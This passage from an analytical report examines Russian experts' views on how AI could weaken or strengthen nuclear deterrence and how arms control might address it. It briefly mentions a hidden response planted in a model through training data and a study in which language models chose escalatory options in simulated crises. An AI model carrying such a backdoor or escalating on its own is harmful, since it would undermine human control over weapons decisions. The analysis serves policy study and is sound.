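The divide Shakirov found between military authors and international relations scholars may have delayed the study of AI, although he did not say so. Civilian specialists apparently overlooked military publications on AI for some years, which is consistent with this explanation. The 2015 model of a logistics system for mobile missile units reached the civilian debate in 2019, when Stefanovich described it together with the encyclopedia entry. Karasev cited both the model and Stefanovich's article in 2020. AI thus entered the analysis of strategic stability around the time civilian authors began to use military work on it.

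The order of events does not establish the cause. Civilian authors may have begun reading the engineers because AI had already become a popular subject. The divide between civilian authors and engineers is also older than the delay in covering AI, and it did not keep missile defence or precision weapons out of the assessments. Specialists with military careers, such as Dvorkin and the generals who answered the 2021 survey, were familiar with military technology, and Bogdanov, who works at a civilian institute, has an engineering degree.

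Burenok worked on both deterrence and AI but seems to have kept them apart, so the separation between the two subjects cannot come only from people failing to read each other. According to Fink, more than a decade before his 2021 article on AI, Burenok led research on "strategic deterrence through the use of force", the idea of using precision strikes to manage escalation. In the 2021 article he writes that AI could change the whole nature of confrontation between states, but in Fink's detailed account he never asks whether it could give one side a reason to strike first.

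Military authors did sometimes connect AI with strategic deterrence. Colonel General Zarudnitsky, whom Fink also quotes, wrote in January 2021 that AI was contributing to new ways of using the armed forces, including "an operation of strategic deterrent forces". But he was writing about how Russia would use its forces, not whether the strategic balance would be stable.

Shakirov recommends that the nuclear powers include AI practitioners in their discussions. His advice suggests another gap, between everyone who writes about nuclear weapons and the people who build AI. That gap could explain why neither group said much about the failures specific to trained models, although there is little direct evidence for it.

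### Burenok's complaint about terms

Burenok complained of a "fashionable tendency" to call simple automation AI because he worried that people who misunderstood AI might never build the real thing, which he considered far more complex than the most complex control system. He was not explaining why analysts ignored AI. If authors used the term too freely, it should have appeared in too many assessments rather than too few.

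Loose use of the term might have persuaded cautious treaty specialists that AI was only a fashion, but no Russian author reports such a reaction. Burenok's own strict definition may also have discouraged assessment. It required a system to improve its own software, which hardly any military system could do in 2021, so an analyst who adopted it would have found almost nothing to assess.

Others also found the vocabulary unsatisfactory. Karasev noted in 2020 that AI still had no universally accepted definition. Shakirov thought the lack of a common language hindered discussion within countries as well as between them. In 2025 Stefanovich still described AI as a name for advances that are not always connected, and suggested that experts compile a glossary.

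But he wants the glossary to cover hypersonic technologies too, and that term is hardly more exact. Stefanovich notes that status seems to play a part when North Korea, Iran or the Houthi movement in Yemen declares a missile hypersonic. Respondents to the 2021 survey still named such weapons. A vague name makes a technology harder to discuss, but specialists have listed vaguely named technologies that worried them.

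### Secrecy and the weak Russian AI industry

Secrecy limited what civilian analysts could say about computers in nuclear command. Karasev complains that so little is known about these systems that it is hard to judge how vulnerable they are to cyberattack. Boulanin and colleagues found little detailed official information on how any nuclear-armed state, not just Russia, saw the role of AI in its nuclear forces.

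Still, governments also keep missile accuracy secret, and analysts on both sides have always estimated it, sometimes badly. They could have made rough assumptions about AI too. Secrecy is a stronger reason to be cautious about the public evidence, because Russian military institutes may have included AI in classified assessments years before 2018, in which case only the public discussion was late.

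The state of Russia's AI industry may also help explain the omission. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy*, military AI research halted after the Soviet collapse as spending fell, and showed signs of recovery only after relations with the West worsened in 2014. "Halted" is probably too strong, given the encyclopedia entry of 2009, but a long decline would have left fewer people able to explain the field to arms control specialists. Fink wrote in 2021 that serious Russian analysis of military AI remained scarce and that the country's civilian AI sector lagged behind those of the United States and China. Riddle's *Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Army* describes the armed forces as adopting AI conservatively, following the American and Chinese militaries.

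However, a weak domestic industry is an odd reason to ignore AI as a threat. Russian assessments have mostly covered American weapons, and Russia did not need its own version of prompt global strike to worry about the American one. By the same logic, an American lead in AI should have attracted more attention.

AI roughly fits the usual pattern of Russian analysts responding to American programmes. Karasev drew heavily on American documents, including the Third Offset Strategy, whose main ideas Chuck Hagel, then US defense secretary, presented in 2014. The first two of its five technological areas were autonomous learning systems and decision-making shared between people and machines. Russian analysts' first texts on AI appeared four years after Hagel's announcement. Their response may have been slower and weaker than the one to Reagan's space-based defence because no single project in the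 strategy was as plainly directed at Soviet or Russian missiles, though none of the Russian analysts gives this explanation.

### Was the technology too immature?

Karasev found almost no specific examples of military AI in 2020, and the computers in nuclear command were often very old and a long way from machine learning. He cites a 2016 American audit that mentions systems averaging 53 years old, including some that control intercontinental missiles.

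A comparison with cyber weapons supports the point. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a set of American essays, calls cyber weapons more mature and describes military uses of AI as "still evolving". It recalls the cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine, which raised fears for the security of nuclear command, and the Stuxnet attack in Iran. Analysts could study these attacks, but before 2018 there was no equally famous case of AI changing the course of a military confrontation.

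Stefanovich comes closest to saying that assessments left AI out because the technology was immature. He explains that he chose to examine hypersonic weapons, AI and military space technologies in his 2025 article partly because they were in regular use, so their impact could be observed. This implies, though he does not say so, that there was less reason to include AI earlier.

Analysts did consider other immature technologies, though. Soviet analysts assessed space-based interceptors that nobody had built, and the 2021 respondents also named future space weapons. Boulanin and colleagues add that AI could affect stability before anyone deploys it, because a state might see a rival's investment as a future threat to its ability to retaliate.

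Immaturity still partly explains why the assessments left AI out, because it made AI much harder to assess than an equally immature space weapon. An orbital interceptor has an obvious purpose even when it exists only on paper, but a learning program could be used for almost anything, from ordering spare parts to finding submarines. Until someone builds a particular system, it is hard to say whose missiles it threatens.

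### Were Western assessments any earlier?

Western analysts were ahead, but probably by only about a year. Of the two works on autonomous weapons and strategic stability that Karasev cites, Altmann and Sauer published the Western one in 2017 and Kozyulin published the Russian one in 2018. Altmann and Sauer argued that speed is an advantage in battle, but when strategic stability is at risk, "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". SIPRI's workshops began in May 2018, and Horowitz and colleagues published their paper in December 2019. Six months later, Boulanin and colleagues still called the conversation about AI's risks "new and speculative".

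American analysts seem to have begun discussing AI only slightly sooner than the Russians, although their theory had a more suitable place for it. Bogdanov explains that the Americans distinguish first-strike stability, which depends on technical matters such as accuracy and survivability, from the wider idea of crisis stability, which covers everything that might push a government to strike first in a crisis. Software that hurries or misleads a leader falls under crisis stability, but it has no obvious place in the Russian military analysts' comparison of forces.

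Western assessments took up AI at about the same time, which weakens every explanation specific to Russia for the years before 2018, including Burenok's complaint, the poor contact between Russian experts and the weakness of Russian industry. Both sides more likely left AI out because the technology was new and would act mainly through weapons and sensors that analysts already counted separately.

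For the years after 2018 the comparison is less clear. SIPRI held workshops and other events in six cities and examined the programmes of eight nuclear-armed states, while in Russia work on the subject depended on a few authors. Western work continued, and Horowitz (2026) cites a 2025 study of AI and nuclear weapons from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The difference looks real, and the separation of Russian experts into two groups could partly explain it. But the comparison is between the most active Western researchers and a cross-section of Russian veterans. Nobody seems to have asked twenty retired American negotiators Savelyev and Alexandria's open question, and they might also have named missile defence, space and cyber weapons.

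The Russian starting date could also change. Bogdanov counts a 2017 Russian volume on the influence of technological factors among the recent comprehensive works on new military technology. If that volume treats AI as a factor in strategic stability, Russian analysts took up the subject no later than Altmann and Sauer.

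## Do Russian analysts expect AI to weaken or strengthen deterrence?

Russian analysts expect AI both to weaken and to strengthen deterrence, sometimes through the same kind of program. In a 2023 survey for the European Leadership Network, Shakirov describes a debate that leans towards seeing AI as destabilising, and recommends that governments also look for stabilising uses.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds plausible arguments on both sides of this question but no empirical evidence to choose between them, because armed forces have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems. He is an American political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Defense Department from 2022 to 2024. One can still break each argument into steps and look for the weakest, and the war in Ukraine has already tested a few of these steps.

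### Finding mobile missiles

Mobile launchers protect a country's ability to retaliate only while the enemy does not know where they are. Drones and satellites could watch the areas where the launchers patrol, and AI could combine the images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow each one. An attacker might then destroy the launchers before they fired. Fear of this would give their owner a reason to launch early in a crisis, even if the tracking system worked less well than both sides believed.

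In 2020, Karasev offered a similar argument about submarines as a hypothesis. PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter on arms control from autumn 2025, treats part of the danger as already real, reporting that AI is being used to improve targeting both for attacks on nuclear forces and for missile defence.

Horowitz thinks the attack itself is the weak step. The attacker would have to track launchers across a large country at the same time, pass their positions to its weapons, and hit the launchers before they moved. After half an hour, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a 20-kilometre radius, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce that area, and halving the delay cuts it to a quarter. But even software that recognises launchers perfectly is of little use if the attacker is not observing the launcher when the warhead arrives.

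In the earlier example of 150 launchers, an attacker that found half of them destroyed 60. If it could track only half of the launchers it found until its warheads landed, it would destroy 30, and 480 of the defender's warheads would survive instead of 360. The share of launchers found therefore overstates the danger unless the attacker can also track them.

Submarines pose a similar problem. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect passing submarines. Horowitz replies that an attacker would need a very large number of sensors, better batteries and smaller electronics, and that underwater vehicles have difficulty communicating. He adds that the risk would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI has done so in at least one field he mentions, mathematics, though that progress does not improve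 batteries. In a 2017 survey, the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for a program to be able to do mathematical research, but such programs were in use by 2026.

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer reached a similar conclusion for SIPRI in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025). They expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. This suggests that AI-assisted tracking threatens Russia's deterrent less than it threatens most others.

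### Missiles and drones that attack in groups

Some Russian experts fear that the United States could use AI to coordinate groups of cruise missiles against Russia's nuclear forces, according to notes on Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network. The missiles would fly extremely low, making them hard to detect by radar, and would rearrange themselves in flight. If defences shot some down, the rest could presumably take over their targets. Russia might then lose part of its deterrent before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

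In 2018, Kozyulin expected AI to let states use nuclear weapons for tactical missions and non-nuclear weapons for strategic ones. One danger of blurring these missions is that a government whose nuclear forces were under conventional attack would have to decide whether to treat the attack as the start of a nuclear war.

SIPRI refers to several attacks of roughly this kind, in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early warning radar. Chernavskikh and Palayer also connect Russia's concern about drones with its revised nuclear deterrence policy of November 2024, which put more emphasis on attacks from the air and space and explicitly included uncrewed aircraft.

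The attacks showed that conventional weapons can reach strategic targets, but did not lead to nuclear use. PIR Center concludes that such strikes are more likely to disrupt and degrade strategic forces than to destroy them, because destroying them takes a lot of time and ammunition. It also finds that both sides' use of force has remained "somewhat measured and gradual".

Bombers parked in the open are much easier targets than silos or launchers on patrol. It is also unclear how much of the damage depended on AI. For a country that might launch on warning, a damaged radar may be more serious than a few lost bombers, because it leaves the leadership less certain about what is happening. The Ukrainian cases therefore support the Russian concern about drones and command systems better than the idea of a conventional disarming strike.

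### Less time to decide

AI could also put pressure on leaders even if it did not threaten their missiles. If it helped armed forces find targets and react faster, a government might fear losing a conventional war, or its own command posts, before it could consider a nuclear response. It might then plan to launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to launch. Either choice would make a mistaken launch more likely. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry rely more on intuitive judgements.

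Stefanovich suggested in 2019 that a rapid loss of stability could revive interest in delegating retaliation to machines. Russian leaders, however, have usually presented speed as an advantage. Putin said at the end of 2022 that recent experience had shown that the most effective weapons work "quickly and almost automatically". He was discussing conventional warfare, but the pressure on nuclear decisions would come from faster conventional warfare.

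Faster computers could also give leaders more time to decide. In the Russian simulations described earlier, the political leadership had three or four minutes. If software shortened the analysis of an attack by a minute, and the leaders received that minute, they would have a quarter to a third more time. But military planners could use the minute to launch sooner instead.

Horowitz also replies that nuclear powers already plan for conventional wars that go badly, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He concedes that this is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack intended to win a conventional battle could also damage the system that controls nuclear weapons.

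SIPRI finds that the danger of hasty decisions is greatest in states that keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, as Russia and the United States do. France has no launch-on-warning posture, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers. Russia is therefore better protected against AI-assisted tracking than most nuclear-armed states, but also more vulnerable to pressure to decide quickly.

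### Mistakes and deception in early warning

Horowitz points out that an AI program for early warning would have to train on simulated nuclear attacks because there are no records of real ones. A simulation may omit a fault or deception that turns out to matter in real use. Karasev's warnings about corrupted data also apply here.

Russian specialists agree that AI should be used but disagree about how much it should do. According to the notes on Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network, Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that people cannot handle the volume of modern radar imagery and wants neural networks to process it. Yury Anoshko, who heads a company that works on warning systems, would let AI do calculations and find faults in radar stations but leave decisions based on the data to people.

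Their disagreement matters because AI does not perform all these tasks equally well. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, which a program can solve by combining data, from mysteries, such as what an enemy intends. Calculating where a missile will land is a puzzle. Stefanovich hoped in 2019 that AI would help establish an attack's scale, source and possible intentions. The scale and source are close to puzzles, but the intentions, which a leader deciding whether to retaliate would most want to know, are a mystery.

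Warnings of a rare event are also hard to trust, even when the system is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives one false alarm a year and that the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. If AI reduced false alarms to one every ten years, still only about one in a hundred would be genuine, and officers who had seen very few alarms might be less inclined to doubt the next one.

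Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that Horowitz describes, people performed a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events that it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments that were always correct contradicted it.

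Horowitz doubts that armed forces would fully automate early warning, since they test their equipment strictly and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. This is a good reply to fears of a fully automatic system, but it is less helpful against automation bias, because the aid in the experiment only gave advice. Horowitz suggests that training officers to expect errors might reduce the bias. Even so, of all the arguments that AI weakens deterrence, the one about automation bias has the best experimental support.

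### How AI could make retaliation more certain

AI could strengthen deterrence if it helped more weapons survive an attack and reach their targets. In his 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich expected AI to make nuclear forces more survivable, more accurate and better able to get past missile defences. He thought this would probably strengthen strategic stability as the Russian Foreign Ministry understands it, since the ministry bases stability on an assured ability to retaliate.

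The argument is convincing for survivability, which helps a country retaliate without giving it much help in striking first. It is less convincing for accuracy, which an attack on silos needs but a retaliatory strike on cities hardly does. An American analyst could take the same improvement in Russian guidance as a sign that Russia was preparing for a disarming strike.

A PIR Center chapter describes conflicting effects of AI on deterrence. AI can improve nuclear command and control, so that retaliation becomes inevitable, and make early warning more reliable. But it can also improve interceptors and help missile defences distinguish warheads from decoys. The chapter calls some of the effects of AI and hypersonic weapons mutually exclusive, and expects the destabilising ones to prevail unless the major powers communicate properly. This is a reasonable political judgement, but the chapter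 does not show how to measure the stabilising effects against the destabilising ones.

Most of the detailed Russian proposals for more dependable forces concern routine matters such as logistics. The notes on the European Leadership Network survey record forecasts for the 2015 logistics model for mobile missile units. Its designers expected it to shorten the management cycle by a factor of 1.9, information processing by an average factor of 2.8, and decision-making by a factor of 1.3. They also expected orders to be twice as likely to get through under nuclear attack or electronic jamming. A launcher that receives fuel and instructions on time can presumably stay on patrol for longer. But these are forecasts for a supply system, so the doubled likelihood can't be assumed to apply to launch orders.

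Other Russian work concerns guarding missile launchers. In 2021 Matvienko and Uvarov listed protecting launchers' patrol routes with drones and robots among the missile forces' tasks for AI. The forces already use the Typhoon-M, which searches for saboteurs with radar and optical sensors, and the Dym-2, a remote-controlled system that protects Yars and Avangard launch sites and can also operate autonomously. Researchers are still working on teaching such systems to tell friend from foe. Sabotage is a smaller danger to the force than a nuclear strike, but better protection against it does not threaten other countries' missiles.

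Kokoshin expects a broader benefit. He argues that AI should give leaders a clear view of the political and military situation, even during cyberattacks, and so reduce the "fog of war". With that view, leaders would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack and could safely wait. In 2025, Stefanovich similarly forecast that AI would improve the analysis of data from satellites, radars and early warning systems over the following decade.

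*Waltzing into uncertainty* (2025), by Luba Zatsepina, who studies Russian deterrence at Liverpool John Moores University, is the most direct reply to this optimism. Zatsepina argues that the stabilising scenarios assume transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rarely exist. She also points out that governments keep many past nuclear crises secret, so a program would learn from incomplete records without anyone knowing what was missing.

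Her objection is strong against tools meant to interpret another government's behaviour, but Russia doesn't need anyone's trust to use AI to forecast when a pump will fail or to guard a patrol route. These more modest uses therefore strengthen deterrence most clearly.

### "Universal" deterrence or an illusion of superiority

Protasov and his co-authors, researchers at the Defence Ministry, describe two possible results of bringing AI into strategic deterrence. Protasov, a reserve colonel, also wrote a 2019 article on deterrence with Sterlin and Kreidin in *Voennaya Mysl*, which Massicot reviewed. The notes on the European Leadership Network survey mention the two results only briefly and don't give the text's date, but the text must have been written by November 2023, when the survey came out.

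The optimistic outcome is "universal" deterrence, in which AI leads to absolute strategic stability. The notes do not explain how this would happen. One plausible reading is that AI would give each side a picture of the other's forces reliable enough to show that an attack would fail. Both sides would need good systems, trust in the results, and forces that could survive an attack, so "absolute" seems too strong a word for this stability.

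In the pessimistic outcome, one side wrongly believes that its superiority is assured. Its leaders might think their systems could find enough enemy missiles or stop enough warheads to win. They would then take greater risks in a crisis, the other side would respond, and the result could be a nuclear war that neither side intended.

Horowitz describes three periods in how people learn to trust a technology. At first they expect more from it than it can deliver. After disappointments they trust it less than they should, even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. This account suggests that illusory superiority is most likely in the first period. Too little trust is also dangerous, because an officer might ignore a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz presents the periods as a conceptual model, and some technologies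 do not go through them.

Even accurate AI would leave some danger. If a program correctly calculated that a disarming strike would succeed, the incentive to strike first would be stronger than before. AI that ended the uncertainty the Soviet authors welcomed in 1987 would strengthen deterrence only if it always predicted that an attack would fail. Protasov's optimistic outcome therefore depends on survivable forces as much as on better information.

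### Stefanovich on perceived threats

By 2025 Stefanovich had become more cautious about predicting AI's effect. He argued in *Russia in Global Affairs* that no one can classify disruptive technologies as strictly stabilising or destabilising. He wrote that much depends on how a state would use them, and that almost any action provokes a response. In his view, the perceived scale of a threat is crucial to which effect a technology has.

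Stefanovich describes a cycle that begins when a state develops a new system, perhaps for its own protection. A rival sees an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage and builds something in reply, which the first state then cites as a reason to build more. In his example, American missile defences prompted Russia to develop the new nuclear delivery systems that Putin presented in 2018, and the United States used those systems to justify developing its own arsenal. AI may be especially likely to start such a cycle because neither side can inspect the other's software, so each has to guess at its quality and purpose.

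Stefanovich's own judgements show how much assessments of stability depend on the observer's position. He writes that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far had more of a stabilising effect, but warns that new technologies could be extremely destabilising if the United States seeks superiority. An American reader might consider the Russian weapons destabilising and American superiority stabilising. Stefanovich's theory would predict this disagreement but provides no way to settle it.

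American and Russian officials have each described the other side's AI as a threat. American statements became prominent in 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned that Russia and China were trying to close the technological gap. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said in 2016 that their progress could lead to "crisis instability". Russian leaders took up AI prominently in 2017. Putin said in 2019 that whoever secured a monopoly in AI would rule the world, and in December 2020 he spoke of "neutralizing threats" from its use by the world's leading armed forces.

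American and Russian policy documents, speeches and interviews up to February 2023 also differ in ways that affect how each government understands stability. Under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, American officials increasingly presented AI as a contest between democratic and authoritarian values, with China as the main rival. Russian officials spoke more about modernising the armed forces, remaining a great power and avoiding dependence on foreign technology. Such statements are better evidence of what officials wanted others to hear than of what they believed in private or what their engineers had built.

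Zatsepina sees a further risk in the differences between Russian and American ideas of deterrence. Russian doctrine has used the term "strategic deterrence" for a continuous combination of military and non-military measures, in peace and in war. An American program built on a narrower idea of deterrence might, even when working as designed, classify a Russian strike meant as a warning as the start of a larger attack. Zatsepina describes her study as conceptual and makes no claim about how far AI has entered Russian nuclear decision-making.

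Actual capabilities matter as well as perception. If an enemy could track most of Russia's mobile launchers, Russia's deterrent would be weaker whether or not Moscow noticed. Stefanovich's argument works best for technologies whose real performance is uncertain, which now includes most military AI.

### Poseidon

Russian specialists disagree about whether autonomy adds to deterrence in weapons such as Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Putin presented in 2018. Those who believe it does are concerned that an enemy could destroy most Russian missiles and intercept the rest. An underwater weapon would avoid missile defences. With no crew, it could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast and still retaliate after an attack on Russia.

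In Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network, Dvorkin worries that Poseidon encourages a nuclear arms race without adding significantly to the deterrent value of Russia's missiles, submarines and bombers. Another Russian author, Tselitskiy, sees Poseidon as the start of a new underwater arms race. Dvorkin's objection is hard to rebut as long as Russia's existing forces can survive an attack, because another weapon would then add little to deterrence.

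Horowitz takes the possible benefits more seriously. He argues that countries with few nuclear platforms might retaliate more reliably if they had uncrewed ones that could stay at sea or in the air for months. He thinks most governments would still reject uncrewed nuclear platforms for fear of losing control, but calls Russia a large exception. In 2016 the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command, Robin Rand, said he preferred a crew on the B-21 bomber, particularly because of its nuclear role. Russian sources, by contrast, have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.

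Horowitz suggests that Russia's interest may come from a sense that its conventional forces are weak, which makes it more reliant on nuclear weapons early in a war. More generally, he expects governments that trust their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI. He also suspects that authoritarian leaders may find automation attractive because they distrust their own soldiers. Neither explanation is evidence of how Moscow decided to build Poseidon. But the first fits Stefanovich's account of perceived threats, since Russian leaders could fear for their deterrent even if calculations showed that it would survive.

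Operating under water would make Poseidon hard to stop, but it could also make the drone hard to control. Underwater communication is slow and difficult, so commanders might struggle to call a drone back after a false alarm. SIPRI notes reports that Poseidon will operate autonomously once deployed, but a drone that navigates without a crew could still need an order to attack. Public evidence does not establish how Russia would divide navigation and attack decisions between people and software. Poseidon looks largely unnecessary for retaliation, and its possible dangers depend on details that Russia keeps secret.

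### Judgements from before today's AI

Several of the Russian arguments are older than the AI systems now in use. Kozyulin wrote in 2018, Stefanovich made his case for more survivable forces in 2019, and Karasev published in 2020. All three wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and were thinking mainly of image recognition, autonomous weapons and programs for narrow tasks.

Arguments about advice to leaders have aged more than arguments about hitting mobile launchers. The difficulty of hitting a mobile launcher depends on distances, flight times and sensors, which language models do little to change. But a program that discusses a crisis in ordinary language can seem to understand it, and SIPRI warns that this ease of use may lead people to overestimate what the system can do. It cites a 2024 study in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. Those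 models are now out of date, so the study shows a kind of error to test for but does not establish how a current model would behave.

Stefanovich was more hopeful in 2025, when he argued that the growing use of language models was giving people a better understanding of AI's limits. Research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn only partly supports him. They found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, and that greater knowledge can reduce this bias. By November 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry had installed a language-model reference system in its confidential network. Russian officers may become more careful or more trusting as a result, depending on how much they learn about the system's mistakes.

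## How do Russian analysts think arms control could deal with AI?

Russian authors have proposed several ways to bring AI into arms control, but hardly any would limit the technology itself. Most would have governments agree on terms, leave certain systems alone or promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Such proposals would have to meet the standard that Viktor Mizin of IMEMO sets out in *The Future of Arms Control* (2025). He calls verification a key criterion, meaning that an agreement should let each side detect militarily important cheating early enough to stop the cheater from benefiting. He also admits that arms control has few supporters in Russia's political elite, apart from a small group of professionals who have to explain that it does not betray the national interest.

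### Counting launchers and checking software

The owner of the 150 mobile launchers in the earlier example, with four warheads each, could make two promises. The first is to have no more than 150 launchers. Inspectors can count launchers at their bases, and satellites can watch for new ones. To cheat by 15, the owner would have to build, house and crew 15 very large vehicles, and would gain 60 warheads.

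In the other case, the rival agrees that its image-recognition software will find no more than 10 per cent of the launchers. Inspectors could test the program on a set of photographs, but the rival could install a better version the next day, and satellites could not detect the change. If the new version found half the launchers, and the rival had the sensors and weapons to use it, the launchers' owner could lose another 48 launchers and 192 warheads in an attack. The rival might refuse even the test, since the results would show which disguises work.

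Vadim Kozyulin, now at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, argues in his 2026 slides on military AI that nobody can ban lethal autonomous weapons or stop their development. His reasons include the impossibility of verification and the lack of trust.

Governments have sometimes agreed to arms limits without inspection. When Moscow and Washington limited each side to 880 nuclear cruise missiles at sea, they agreed to exchange deployment plans every year, without inspections to check them. Mizin thinks a complete ban on these missiles would be easier to verify than a numerical limit, presumably because a single missile would prove a violation. A ban on one use of AI would have the same advantage over a limit on the quality of AI, but inspectors would have to be able to recognise the forbidden program.

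Mizin distrusts informal arrangements. He argues that a new administration can drop them even more easily than a ratified treaty, and that the two sides may not be sure what they agreed to. But his own account of arms control history shows that a binding text is not enough either. The Hague conference of 1899 banned asphyxiating gas, but the powers used it in the First World War.

### A glossary and a list of fears

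Shakirov, a Russian specialist writing for a Western institute, ended his 2023 survey with eight recommendations to governments, mainly the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He worked at the PIR Center and the Diplomatic Academy before becoming a doctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins University, according to the European Leadership Network.

Shakirov suggests that the five powers add a section on AI or, more broadly, on the security of command and control to their existing glossary of key nuclear terms. Stefanovich made a similar suggestion in 2025. Governments would have to agree on definitions but would not have to give anything up, so there would be little to verify. However, agreeing on how to define a weapon would not prevent states from building it.

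A glossary would still settle what counts as AI. Mizin uses the term to mean expert programs for processing data and control as well as machine learning. Under his definition, a promise about AI would cover some older automation that the narrow definition leaves out, so two governments could agree to the same wording but commit to different things.

Shakirov also proposes "fear-mapping". Governments would list what they are afraid of, such as an error in an AI system setting off a nuclear war, then analyze each fear and look for ways to prevent the outcome. This would be useful because people in this debate often go straight to the worst case. But a rival could learn from an honest list where a state feels vulnerable, so officials might only offer fears that were already public.

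His suggestion about audits comes closer to verification. He wants governments to study how other fields assess the risks of AI and build confidence in how it works. A state could then explain how it tests a program without handing the program over. Other governments would still have to trust that the tested version was the one in use.

### Exchanges between experts

Shakirov proposes that the nuclear powers meet regularly to discuss AI in nuclear command and decision-making. Their only obligation would be to attend, and any absence would be obvious. Mizin also wants AI on the agenda of future discussions between Russia, the United States and China, but in the same article he calls it unrealistic to seek China's direct participation in three-way arms control negotiations in the short term. These positions are consistent if he means discussions that need not lead to a treaty.

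For now, he considers meetings of the UN Security Council's five permanent members perhaps the most effective forum for nuclear arms control, because the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has stagnated and real Russian-American talks have not resumed.

Western and international institutions have organised most of the unofficial exchanges that Kozyulin reviews. These exchanges include an international panel on autonomous weapons (2017–2022) and a round table run by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The only bilateral dialogue on his list is between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington.

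Exchanges between experts can teach each side how the other uses its terms and what it worries about. That would help in later negotiations, provided that the participants had some access to their governments. The main objection is that such talks can go on for years without changing any weapons.

### Leaving command systems alone

Soviet-American treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means", the satellites and other equipment it used to monitor compliance. Experts have since discussed extending the rule to cyberattacks, civilian satellites and more countries. Shakirov asks whether the rule could also protect AI used in nuclear forces, and which targets should be off limits to hackers. Mizin wants states to agree not to disrupt one another's early warning systems, as did some respondents to the 2021 survey.

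In practice, a state would promise not to break into the protected computers, corrupt their data or jam their communications. Compliance would be hard to check. The victim might discover an intrusion without being able to prove who was responsible, and a hidden response planted through a model's training data could go unnoticed until someone triggered it. Each state would also have to tell its rivals which computers it most wanted to protect.

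A further objection concerns war. In a PIR Center chapter on arms control, Stefanovich observes that the new technologies multiply the force of modern weapons and are therefore becoming a primary target, even for pre-emptive attack. If the same satellite serves both nuclear and conventional forces, an army that spares it gives up a real advantage. He mentions one encouraging precedent, an agreement still in place between India and Pakistan not to target each other's nuclear infrastructure. But such infrastructure is mostly buildings at known locations, unlike software or data.

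Mizin's most practical suggestion is to revive an almost thirty-year-old plan for a joint centre where Russia and the United States would share data on missile launches. Each side could see whether the other's data arrived. A second source would also help an officer question a false alarm, whether it came from an old computer or a neural network. The two governments never opened the centre, even when relations were much better, which is a reason to doubt that they would open it now.

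### Limits on the weapons that carry AI

Negotiators could limit the number of missiles and drones that use AI if they cannot count the software itself. Mizin proposes that experts examine possible limits on the build-up of new weapons, including drones and hypersonic, anti-satellite and cyber weapons. He also suggests that a successor to New START could ban all nuclear and conventional cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. A milder version would require each side to announce every year how many of these missiles it planned to have and which ships, submarines and aircraft could carry them.

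Mizin's cruise missile proposal would cover the weapons that some Russian experts fear the United States could coordinate with AI to attack nuclear forces, though he does not present it as a measure on AI. He concedes that any limit is problematic because Washington wants to revive a nuclear cruise missile for its navy. He also reports that the Russian military has traditionally opposed including long-range hypersonic systems in a new strategic treaty.

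Shakirov makes a more modest proposal, that governments begin by analysing how serious a threat conventional weapons that use AI could pose to nuclear forces and their command systems.

Stefanovich prefers to start from the "security equation", which Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described in 2021. It would cover all offensive and defensive arms, nuclear or not, that can perform strategic tasks. AI could count in this equation only by making some weapon more effective. Stefanovich adds that Russia's concern with parity is shifting from the quantity of arms to their quality, which AI would change and which inspectors find hardest to measure.

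Counting weapons would be the most familiar way to check compliance, but it would miss improvements in their software. A hundred missiles that share information in flight might do more damage than 150 that do not. Small drones are also hard to count. Limits on weapon numbers would barely affect the search for mobile launchers, which depends on satellites and data analysis that a state can improve without adding weapons.

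### Codes of conduct

Codes of conduct for military AI have come mainly from Western governments and organisations. Kozyulin lists a code that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, published in August 2021, and a political declaration that the United States issued in 2023. Under the US declaration, states should respect international law, keep AI under human oversight, test it and be transparent about it. He also discusses the summits on the responsible military use of AI held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. In his account, participants in A Coruña turned from general declarations to standards and procedures.

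A global commission of experts connected with the summits went further in September 2025. It wanted people to remain responsible for a military AI system from design to use, and recommended a permanent dialogue among many states. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, summarises the commission's report.

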